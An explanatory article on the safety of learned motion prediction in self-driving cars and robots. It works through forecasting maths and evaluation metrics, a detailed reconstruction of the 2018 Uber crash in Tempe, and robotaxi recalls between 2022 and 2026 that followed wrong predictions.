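# Safety and reliability of learned motion prediction in autonomous vehicles and mobile robots

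## What a motion predictor does and how a planner uses it

Motion prediction, or trajectory forecasting, estimates where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from their past movement and their surroundings. Self-driving cars and mobile robots need these estimates because they cannot stop or swerve instantly. A car at 36 km/h covers ten metres every second, so its software must choose a path before it can see what other road users will do. The simplest prediction methods extend an object's current speed and heading. Most recent methods are neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. The inner workings of these networks are hard to inspect, which makes it hard to tell when their forecasts are safe to act on.

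A motion predictor, or predictor, is a model that predicts the likely future paths of road users from their recent movement and the scene around them. These road users are called agents. The ego vehicle is the vehicle or robot that carries the software, and the planner is the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches, usually three to eight seconds for cars.

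### One pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s along a city street, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb 15 metres ahead, facing the road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for handling such a scene as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next.

Motion prediction starts with sensor data. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an article by the US robotaxi operator Waymo, lidar (ranging with laser light) supplies exact three-dimensional geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Lidar alone would detect pedestrians poorly because they return few laser points. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) cites a best detection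 score on the public KITTI benchmark of 56% for pedestrians, compared with 93% for vehicles.

A perception module detects the pedestrian in the sensor data and estimates their position and velocity, while a localization module works out where the car is on its map. Tracking then joins detections from successive moments into a history, which shows that the same person has stood still for two seconds. Measured from the moving car, a motionless pedestrian approaches at 10 m/s, so the software has to subtract the car's own movement to get the pedestrian's. Real tracks also contain noise and gaps, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues warn that a predictor trained as if tracks were error-free will do worse on the road.

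The predictor's input is called the scene context. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the agent's past states, the past states of nearby agents, the road layout, and traffic guidance such as lights and speed limits. For the pedestrian at the kerb, that means two seconds of standing still, the approaching car, the edge of the road and perhaps a crossing with a red light. Maps help some models much more than others. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that lane centrelines cut LaneGCN's six-second error from 1.90 to 1.35 metres, while a map component in QCNet cut the error only from 0.82 to 0.78. Lanes constrain cars much more than they constrain pedestrians.

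### Several futures, each with a weight

The same past can lead to different futures, so a single predicted path will not do. The pedestrian may wait or may cross. Many current predictors therefore return a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions over paths. Motzkus and colleagues give the formula for Wayformer, a widely used predictor built on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

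p(x | c) ≈ Σₘ πₘ N(x | μₘ, Σₘ)

Here x is the agent's future path, a list of positions at successive time steps, and c is the scene context. The first Σ sums over the modes, which are the alternative futures in the forecast. The weight πₘ is the probability of mode m, and the weights add up to 1. N is a Gaussian distribution centred on μₘ, the path that mode m predicts. Σₘ is the covariance of that distribution, not a sum, and it describes how far and in which directions the true positions are likely to scatter around the predicted path.

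With two modes and one-second time steps, the forecast for the pedestrian might have a waiting mode with π = 0.7 and a crossing mode with π = 0.3. In the waiting mode, μ stays at 0 metres from the kerb for all three seconds, with a spread of perhaps 20 centimetres because people shift their feet. In the crossing mode, μ is 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 metres into the road after one, two and three seconds, which is ordinary walking pace. The spread in this mode grows with time because a small difference in speed adds up. A model trained to minimise squared error and limited to one path would tend towards the weighted average of the two modes. After three seconds, that average is 0.3 × 4.2 = 1.26 metres from the kerb, which puts the pedestrian in the traffic lane at a point where they are very unlikely to be in either mode.

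Wayformer forecasts one agent at a time. This keeps the problem manageable, but it leaves out which futures of different agents would occur together. For example, separate forecasts for a pedestrian and an oncoming cyclist do not show whether the pedestrian crosses in the same future in which the cyclist brakes.

The planner receives these weighted paths and usually discards any of its own candidate paths that may lead to a collision, then chooses among the rest. At 10 m/s, the car reaches the pedestrian's line in 1.5 seconds. In the crossing mode, the pedestrian is by then 2.1 metres from the kerb, directly in front of the car. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop the car within 12.5 metres, 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian's line, but a quarter-second delay in braking would use up that margin.

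A very simple planner that assigns a penalty of 1 to braking and 1,000 to a collision shows how the weights affect decisions. At a crossing probability of 0.3, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, so the car brakes. It would still brake at a probability of 0.01, but below 0.001 it would drive on. Real planners consider many other factors, including comfort, traffic law and the chance to brake later, but any planner that uses the probabilities inherits their errors, and the error that matters most may be in the probability of an unlikely mode.

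Finally, a control module converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robataxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* reports that the software in vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, forecasts up to about eight seconds ahead and updates its forecasts every tenth of a second. If the pedestrian leans forward, the weights on their possible movements can change well before they step off the kerb.

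### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly grade predictors by distance. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and actual position, averaged over all time steps up to the horizon. The final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last time step only. Say the pedestrian does cross, a little more slowly than the crossing mode predicted:

| Time | Actual distance from kerb | Crossing mode (π = 0.3) | Error | Waiting mode (π = 0.7) | Error |
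|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.3 m | 1.4 m | 0.1 m | 0 m | 1.3 m |
| 2 s | 2.6 m | 2.8 m | 0.2 m | 0 m | 2.6 m |
| 3 s | 3.6 m | 4.2 m | 0.6 m | 0 m | 3.6 m |

The crossing mode has an ADE of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3 metres and an FDE of 0.6 metres. The waiting mode has an ADE of 2.5 metres and an FDE of 3.6 metres. With several modes, the usual score is minADE, the ADE of the mode closest to what happened, which here is 0.3 metres. This is much better than the average of 1.35 metres for a small version of Wayformer that Motzkus and colleagues trained on four public driving datasets.

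But the most probable mode had the pedestrian standing still. This does not affect minADE, because the calculation does not use the probabilities. If the predictor had given the crossing mode a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.3, minADE would still be 0.3 metres, and the simple planner above would have driven into the pedestrian. MinADE also uses the mode closest to the pedestrian's actual path, which the planner does not know in advance. And a predictor can improve its minADE just by spreading its modes over more possibilities, because an extra mode can lower the minimum but never raise it.

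### Uncertain people and unfamiliar scenes

Some of the uncertainty in a forecast, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from people behaving unpredictably. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list pedestrians who stop abruptly to check a phone, turn to greet someone or hesitate halfway across. The pedestrian at the kerb may not have decided yet whether to cross, and more training data would not remove this uncertainty. The weights and spreads of the Gaussian mixture are meant to represent it, and a planner can respond to it, for instance by slowing down until the pedestrian's intention is clear.

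Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model. If the figure at the kerb is a child lying on a sledge and the training recordings come from cities without snow, more data would help, because sledges move in fairly regular ways. But the mixture has no term for "nothing like this in the training data". Its weights add up to 1 whatever the input, so the network may well return a probability of 0.95 for waiting, with the same apparent precision as for an adult on a dry pavement. Hedging between the modes does not protect the planner, because their probabilities are unreliable. One common remedy is to train several networks separately and compare their forecasts, which tend to diverge where training data were scarce, although the networks can also all be wrong in the same way.

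The word "anomaly" also causes confusion in this field because it can mean that a road user is behaving oddly, that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, or that a forecast is wrong. Any of these can happen without the others.

A driver who runs a red light without slowing is behaving unusually, but a good predictor can still correctly put most of its probability on the car going through, because a large fleet records many red-light runners and undiminished speed just before the stop line is a strong clue. A street where snow hides the markings, in a town where nobody collected training data, is an out-of-distribution input. Even so, if a pedestrian there behaves ordinarily, waiting for the green light and walking straight across, the forecast may be accurate to within centimetres. In the worked example, the pedestrian stepped off a kerb into a gap in traffic,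 which is ordinary behaviour that appears thousands of times in any urban dataset, yet the most probable forecast was wrong.

That last error does not necessarily mean the predictor is faulty. If its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, the waiting mode will be wrong for the three in ten such pedestrians who cross. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would flag the snowy town, where the forecast was good, but miss the error at the kerb.

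### Modular and end-to-end systems

So far, this section has described the predictor as a separate part whose output engineers can read, as in a modular system. The modules do not have to be neural networks. According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, has offered one predictor for obstacles that do not follow a lane, another for vehicles in a single lane and another for manoeuvres across several lanes. Modularity makes faults easier to trace and parts easier to replace. Nebot and Berrio Perez see its weakness as the need to keep writing rules for an endless supply of rare situations.

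An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Engineers train the whole system at once, using errors in its driving to adjust every stage. Such a system can slow down for a pedestrian at the kerb without ever outputting a forecast of where that person will go. For example, the end-to-end module in *DiffVLA++* (2025), a research system, outputs only the current states of the agents around the car, a map of the scene, and the ego vehicle's future path.

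The modular and end-to-end categories overlap. "End-to-end" describes a way of training, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and engineers can train a system of several modules this way, as Waymo does. Abdel Madjid and colleagues described Waymo's system as modular in 2025, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid. A fast network fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths for the car. Training signals pass through all three parts, but the system still represents objects and road elements explicitly, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

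Zoox (2026) stays closer to the classical chain and lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control as five integrated functions. It adds an independent collision check, which has its own perception and can overrule the planned path. The Chinese operator WeRide reported that it moved towards a more data-driven system in 2025 by incorporating end-to-end learning. Tesla is furthest from the classical chain. Its robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, use only cameras, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that its end-to-end Full Self-Driving software provides all perception and planning. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, describes the core of the supervised version sold to drivers as a neural network that imitates good human driving.

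Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that the explicit modular approach was much easier to debug, but says Tesla found human values too difficult to write as code. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Both men are defending their own products, and according to Understanding AI, the real differences are probably smaller than either side admits.

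If a system outputs no forecast, an examiner cannot compute ADE or otherwise compare a forecast with what the pedestrian then did. The examiner can only judge the driving itself or look for an implicit forecast in the network's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. One tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites those numbers as a few features that people can try to interpret.

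## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, was driving itself with one human operator behind the wheel. The system was modular and recorded its forecasts, so investigators could compare the path it predicted for Herzberg with the path she took. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published the comparison in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

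### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand of two through lanes at just under the 45 mph limit, or about 20 m/s. Herzberg came from the median on the car's left and walked straight across the road. There was no crosswalk, but there were street lights. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 metres ahead. "Other" in the table is the system's class for unknown objects.

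| Time to impact | Speed | Class assigned to Herzberg | Path predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static and left through lane, alternating |
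| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly near the end for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip.

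### How a change of class erased her movement

The predictor combined a goal typical of the object's class with the object's tracking history. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the predictor stopped using the object's earlier positions.

By 4.2 seconds before impact, Herzberg had been walking in the radar's view for 1.4 seconds. But the lidar had just changed her class from "other" to "vehicle", which left the predictor with no history for her. It could not calculate a velocity from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. The system handled objects classed as "other" even less well, because it assigned them no goal and considered them possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

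Some forecasts were wrong even when the system had tracking history to use. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had kept the same classification for 0.3 seconds and so had some history again, but it predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left through lane, at right angles to her actual movement. The system evidently gave more weight to the goal of following the lane than to the few positions it had recorded.

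The system also did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still predict such a person's path from their observed velocity, provided that it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this partly to the lack of a crosswalk but does not explain how a crosswalk would affect the classification. People crossing between junctions were foreseeable, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

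### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified Herzberg as static and partly in the car's lane, and it planned to pass her on the right, which was the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking force builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system entered "action suppression", in which it deliberately held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no need.

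After the one-second delay, the system would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Most of the useful time had already passed when suppression began. The car was then about 22 metres from her, based on its recorded speeds. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit but within the 9 m/s² that police tests found the car could reach on that road. Even without the one-second wait, the car would by a rough calculation have hit her at more than 30 mph, because at a jerk of 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

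### Learned parts and hand-written rules

*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for AI-based systems, states that machine-learned components detected and classified objects and predicted their trajectories. This is likely true of classification, but the claim about prediction is harder to reconcile with the NTSB investigation, one of the study's two main sources. The NTSB describes fixed design rules under which the system assigned a goal to each class of object, ignored an object's tracking history after its class changed, and predicted no movement for unknown objects. The NTSB also says that prediction relied on many other factors, which it does not describe, so some of them may have been learned. The braking thresholds and the one-second wait were hand-written.

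Rule-based prediction was normal at the time. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), published six months after the crash, reports that most deployed self-driving systems used engineered methods. These typically extended an object's motion with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity from noisy measurements, or matched a vehicle to a lane on the map and assumed the vehicle would follow that lane. The paper warns that lane matching is sensitive to wrong matches, and in Tempe the system matched a pedestrian to a lane. *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (2018) compared a new learned predictor with the same two methods.

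On this evidence, a classifier that was probably learned kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and hand-written rules produced a bad forecast after each change. Nothing in the investigation shows that a neural network mispredicted her path.

### What a constant-velocity forecast would have shown

The simplest alternative keeps every position, ignores the class and extends the current motion in a straight line. The NTSB gives enough measurements for a rough test. At 5.6 seconds Herzberg was 3.0 metres from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, whose edge, going by the road and lane widths, was about 6.0 metres from the kerb. She had therefore covered 3.0 metres in 1.7 seconds, a speed of 1.76 m/s. Her forecast distance from the kerb, t seconds later, is

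x(t) = 6.0 + 1.76 t

The car's lane ran from 10.2 to 14.3 metres. By the formula, she enters it after 2.4 seconds. That is 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system first recorded her as partly in the car's path. At impact, after 3.9 seconds, the formula gives her position as 12.9 metres, well inside the lane.

The car was then 74 metres away. Within Uber's limits on braking and jerk, it needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have waited to brake until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. Ordinary braking would have been enough, so the system would not have treated the situation as an emergency or started the one-second wait.

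This forecast is uncertain. An error of half a metre in the second position shifts the predicted position at impact by more than 1.6 metres, enough to put Herzberg near the edge of the lane or beyond it. The forecast also depends on the software recognising that the radar's "vehicle" and the lidar's "other" were the same object. Even so, a forecast of someone walking across the road towards the car's lane is a reason for a planner to slow down, whereas the software's actual predictions, "static" and "along the left lane", were not.

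Uber's test supports the same conclusion. Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, which kept the tracking history when an object's classification changed. In the replay, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. But the software also included several other changes, including better classification of Herzberg, so the replay cannot show that keeping the history alone would have been enough.

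### An alarm on repeated reclassification

The changes in Herzberg's classification were a warning that something was wrong. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the Tempe crash when proposing a rule that software can check: a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. The system's record of Herzberg first breaks this rule between 5.2 and 3.8 seconds before impact, depending on whether the radar detection counts and how strictly one reads the rule. Even the later time is 1.6 seconds before the last chance to stop with ordinary braking.

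*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a simpler check, which raises an alarm if the predicted class changes from A to B and back to A within a set time. The paper applies it to medical data with a limit of 30 seconds. Uber's system made this kind of change when it classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as "other", and then as a vehicle again by 4.2 seconds before impact.

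Such checks need little computing time. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) ran a monitor live in a driving simulator, in scenes that included a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road. With ten objects in view, each check took about 0.6 milliseconds. The rules tested whether detections persisted and moved smoothly, although the rule language can also compare object classes. The paper does not report how often the alarms were right.

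False alarms are the bigger obstacle. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that 2.1% of agents changed class in 1,118 hours of driving data from the ride-hailing company Lyft. That is about six agents a minute, far too many for a car to brake for each one. Smoothing the classes over half a second removed only 1 to 3% of the changes. Most changes involved the class "unknown", and counting only those between known classes leaves 14,500 agents, or about 13 an hour. But under that narrower rule, the alarm in Tempe might have come only when the classification changed from vehicle to bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, leaving 0.4 seconds to begin braking.

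The benefit also depends on what the alarm does. A chime might have made the operator look up in time. A command to slow down would not have required her attention, but it would also have caused the needless braking that Uber was trying to avoid.

Ivanovic and colleagues propose a predictor that takes the probabilities of all classes as input, rather than a single class. If an object is rated 50% bicycle and 40% pedestrian, a small shift between the two need not change the forecast abruptly. This improved forecasts where classification was uncertain. It works less well if the classifier is overconfident. In the Lyft data, the most likely class had an average probability above 90%, even though objects' classes sometimes switched.

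### The causes the Board named

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

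The National Transportation Safety Board listed as contributing causes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It treated the prediction failure as a known type of limitation whose risk Uber did not manage adequately.

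Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

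In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that the operator's loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips on the same route. He finds it inexplicable that the Board named her as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The Board's own finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation supports his argument, but it does not excuse her for watching a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, as Ryan et al. note.

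### What Uber changed

Uber halted all public-road testing the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. According to the NTSB, the predictor now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second wait, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber also moved its own radars to another frequency and then left Volvo's emergency braking on.

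Uber reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking. This is weak evidence about the road in Tempe. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, which means far fewer situations become emergencies.

The company also put two operators back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and created an independent safety department. It expected a full safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, to take four to five years. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer has since acquired the group, and the Board closed its recommendation on the safety management system in April 2024.

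## Robotaxi recalls over wrong predictions, 2022 to 2026

Federal investigators published the forecasts Uber's software made in Tempe almost second by second. The public learns about later errors by driverless cars mostly from what operators report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report and remedy it, a process called a recall. In the recalls described here, the operators owned the cars and usually installed new software before filing the report. A recall often covers the whole driverless fleet because every car runs the same software, so the number of recalled vehicles doesn't show how many malfunctioned.

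Between 2022 and 2025, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed at least six recalls involving a wrong prediction or a change in how the software made predictions.

### Vehicles joined to other vehicles

On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The bus had pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and its rear section hid the front one as it entered the lane. The bus then slowed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise reported in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car hit the bus at about 10 mph and injured nobody.

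The car could clearly see the rear section of the bus, which it was about to hit, but it acted on a forecast for the front section, which it could not see. The two sections move together, so if the rear slows, the front has slowed as well. The software used this link in only one direction, applying its old forecast for the front section to the rear.

Cruise's cars encountered articulated buses every day, but the error occurred only under specific conditions. A car had to see both sections of the bus and then lose sight of the front one, and the bus had to slow close to the car within the next few seconds. Cruise had been using the faulty software since 12 January. It updated all 300 vehicles two days after the crash, and its tests indicated that the error would not recur.

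Waymo also issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Neither article attributes the fault to prediction, but the software again had to retain information about something it could no longer see.

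On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car struck a pickup that was being towed backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane on the right. The Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The error could occur when the wheels on a towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned sharply, so that the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of tracking behind the truck.

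Waymo does not describe the path its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck and clear the lane, or that it would drive in the direction its wheels pointed, as if it were not being towed. A constant-velocity forecast, like the one tested on the Tempe data above, would probably have been more accurate than either, because an object towed along a straight road at a fixed angle moves in the same direction and at the same speed as the truck. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

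### Overconfidence

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edges out of a driveway, perpendicular to the road, approaches the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The planner might then choose a path based on that prediction and be unable to correct it in time. Zoox does not describe the path, but the robotaxi may have steered towards the space it expected to be clear behind the other car, which stayed blocked when the car stopped.

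Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. A slower car probably has enough room to recover once the forecast changes. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph. Each half-second of delay at 40 mph adds another 9 metres. Zoox halted all its driverless vehicles, then two days later resumed service in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph. By 17 April it had installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles.

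A single collision cannot prove that a forecast was overconfident, because calibrated forecasts are also sometimes wrong. To show overconfidence, Zoox would have to count how often the cars stopped across many similar forecasts. It has published neither the forecast's probability nor such a count. The remedy depends on whether the forecast was overconfident, because even with a well-calibrated 95% forecast, a planner has to prepare for the other 5%.

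In 2026, Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat, issued a recall covering 223 vehicles. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), their software could execute "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", such as merging without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane. Avride does not name prediction as the cause. "High confidence" describes the car's own manoeuvre, and a car can merge into another because the software failed to detect it, predicted its path wrongly or left too small a margin.

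The crashes behind the recall suggest that prediction was at most part of the problem. In *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In its report, Avride says NHTSA cited 21 incidents but does not explain the difference. In some crashes, the cars hit stationary objects, for which the correct forecast is that they will not move. In another, a car changing lanes at 7 mph hit a heavy truck that was driving straight, according to a copy of the crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Even a straight-line forecast would have been correct for the truck, but a wrong forecast that the truck would make room could have caused the same crash.

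Avride limited the car's sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict, a remedy that did not depend on better forecasts. It finished installing these changes in April 2026 and later began adding a collision warning for the operator.

### Braking that caused crashes

A wrong forecast can also make a car brake when it would be safer to keep moving. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the car stopped in the intersection. The other vehicle then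 left the turn lane, continued straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

Cruise considered the forecast reasonable because the vehicle was in a right-turn lane, but its speed made a right turn unlikely. Taking a corner with a ten-metre radius at 40 mph requires a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver therefore had to brake sharply or go straight on, and a forecast with several modes could have given weight to both. As in Tempe, the forecast seems to have given more weight to the lane than to the movement. By Cruise's account, the reflexive planner responded to the same expected right turn, so it could not correct the error.

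Cruise argued that the car had chosen the smaller of two risks, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. But Cruise determined that its updated software would have avoided the crash. The company stopped making unprotected left turns until it had installed the new software on all 80 vehicles in July 2022.

According to Cruise, this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 similar driverless left turns. The underlying rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from one event. Under standard assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in almost five million.

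In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily. Both crashes injured the motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025). On 24 April in Las Vegas, a vehicle with a safety driver braked too hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind the other vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. Zoox told NHTSA that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard. The incorrect prediction was apparently about the motorcycle itself, and braking is a poor response to a vehicle approaching from behind.

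The investigation found more cases. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, a group that includes motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Three of the four caused injuries. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither braking problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes mild. It still recalled 258 vehicles, all of which had new software by November 2024. It reported no cases of either problem after April 2024.

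The harder a car brakes, the larger the gap a vehicle behind it needs to avoid a collision. Suppose a motorcycle is following a car, both at 30 mph, and the rider needs 1.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 7 m/s². The rider needs a gap of about three metres if the car brakes at 2 m/s², and about 20 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s².

The simple planner described earlier assigned a penalty of 1 to braking and 1,000 to a collision, so it braked whenever the probability of a collision was above 0.001. If hard braking carries a 2% risk of an equally serious collision from behind, its expected penalty is 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21, and the planner should brake hard only when the probability of the collision ahead exceeds 0.021. To set that threshold, the software needs to forecast the traffic behind the car as well as in front. Where there is time, braking early and gently avoids much of this trade-off.

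### The same error in every car

After a Waymo car hit a pickup being towed in Phoenix, the tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later. If two human drivers each had a 1% chance of misjudging the odd vehicle, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would hit it would be 1 in 10,000. Two cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake in nearly identical scenes, so the chance that both would hit it would be closer to 1 in 100. Waymo does not mention any warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet.

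A later error affected more vehicles. Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on before the lights stopped flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and links the behaviour to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

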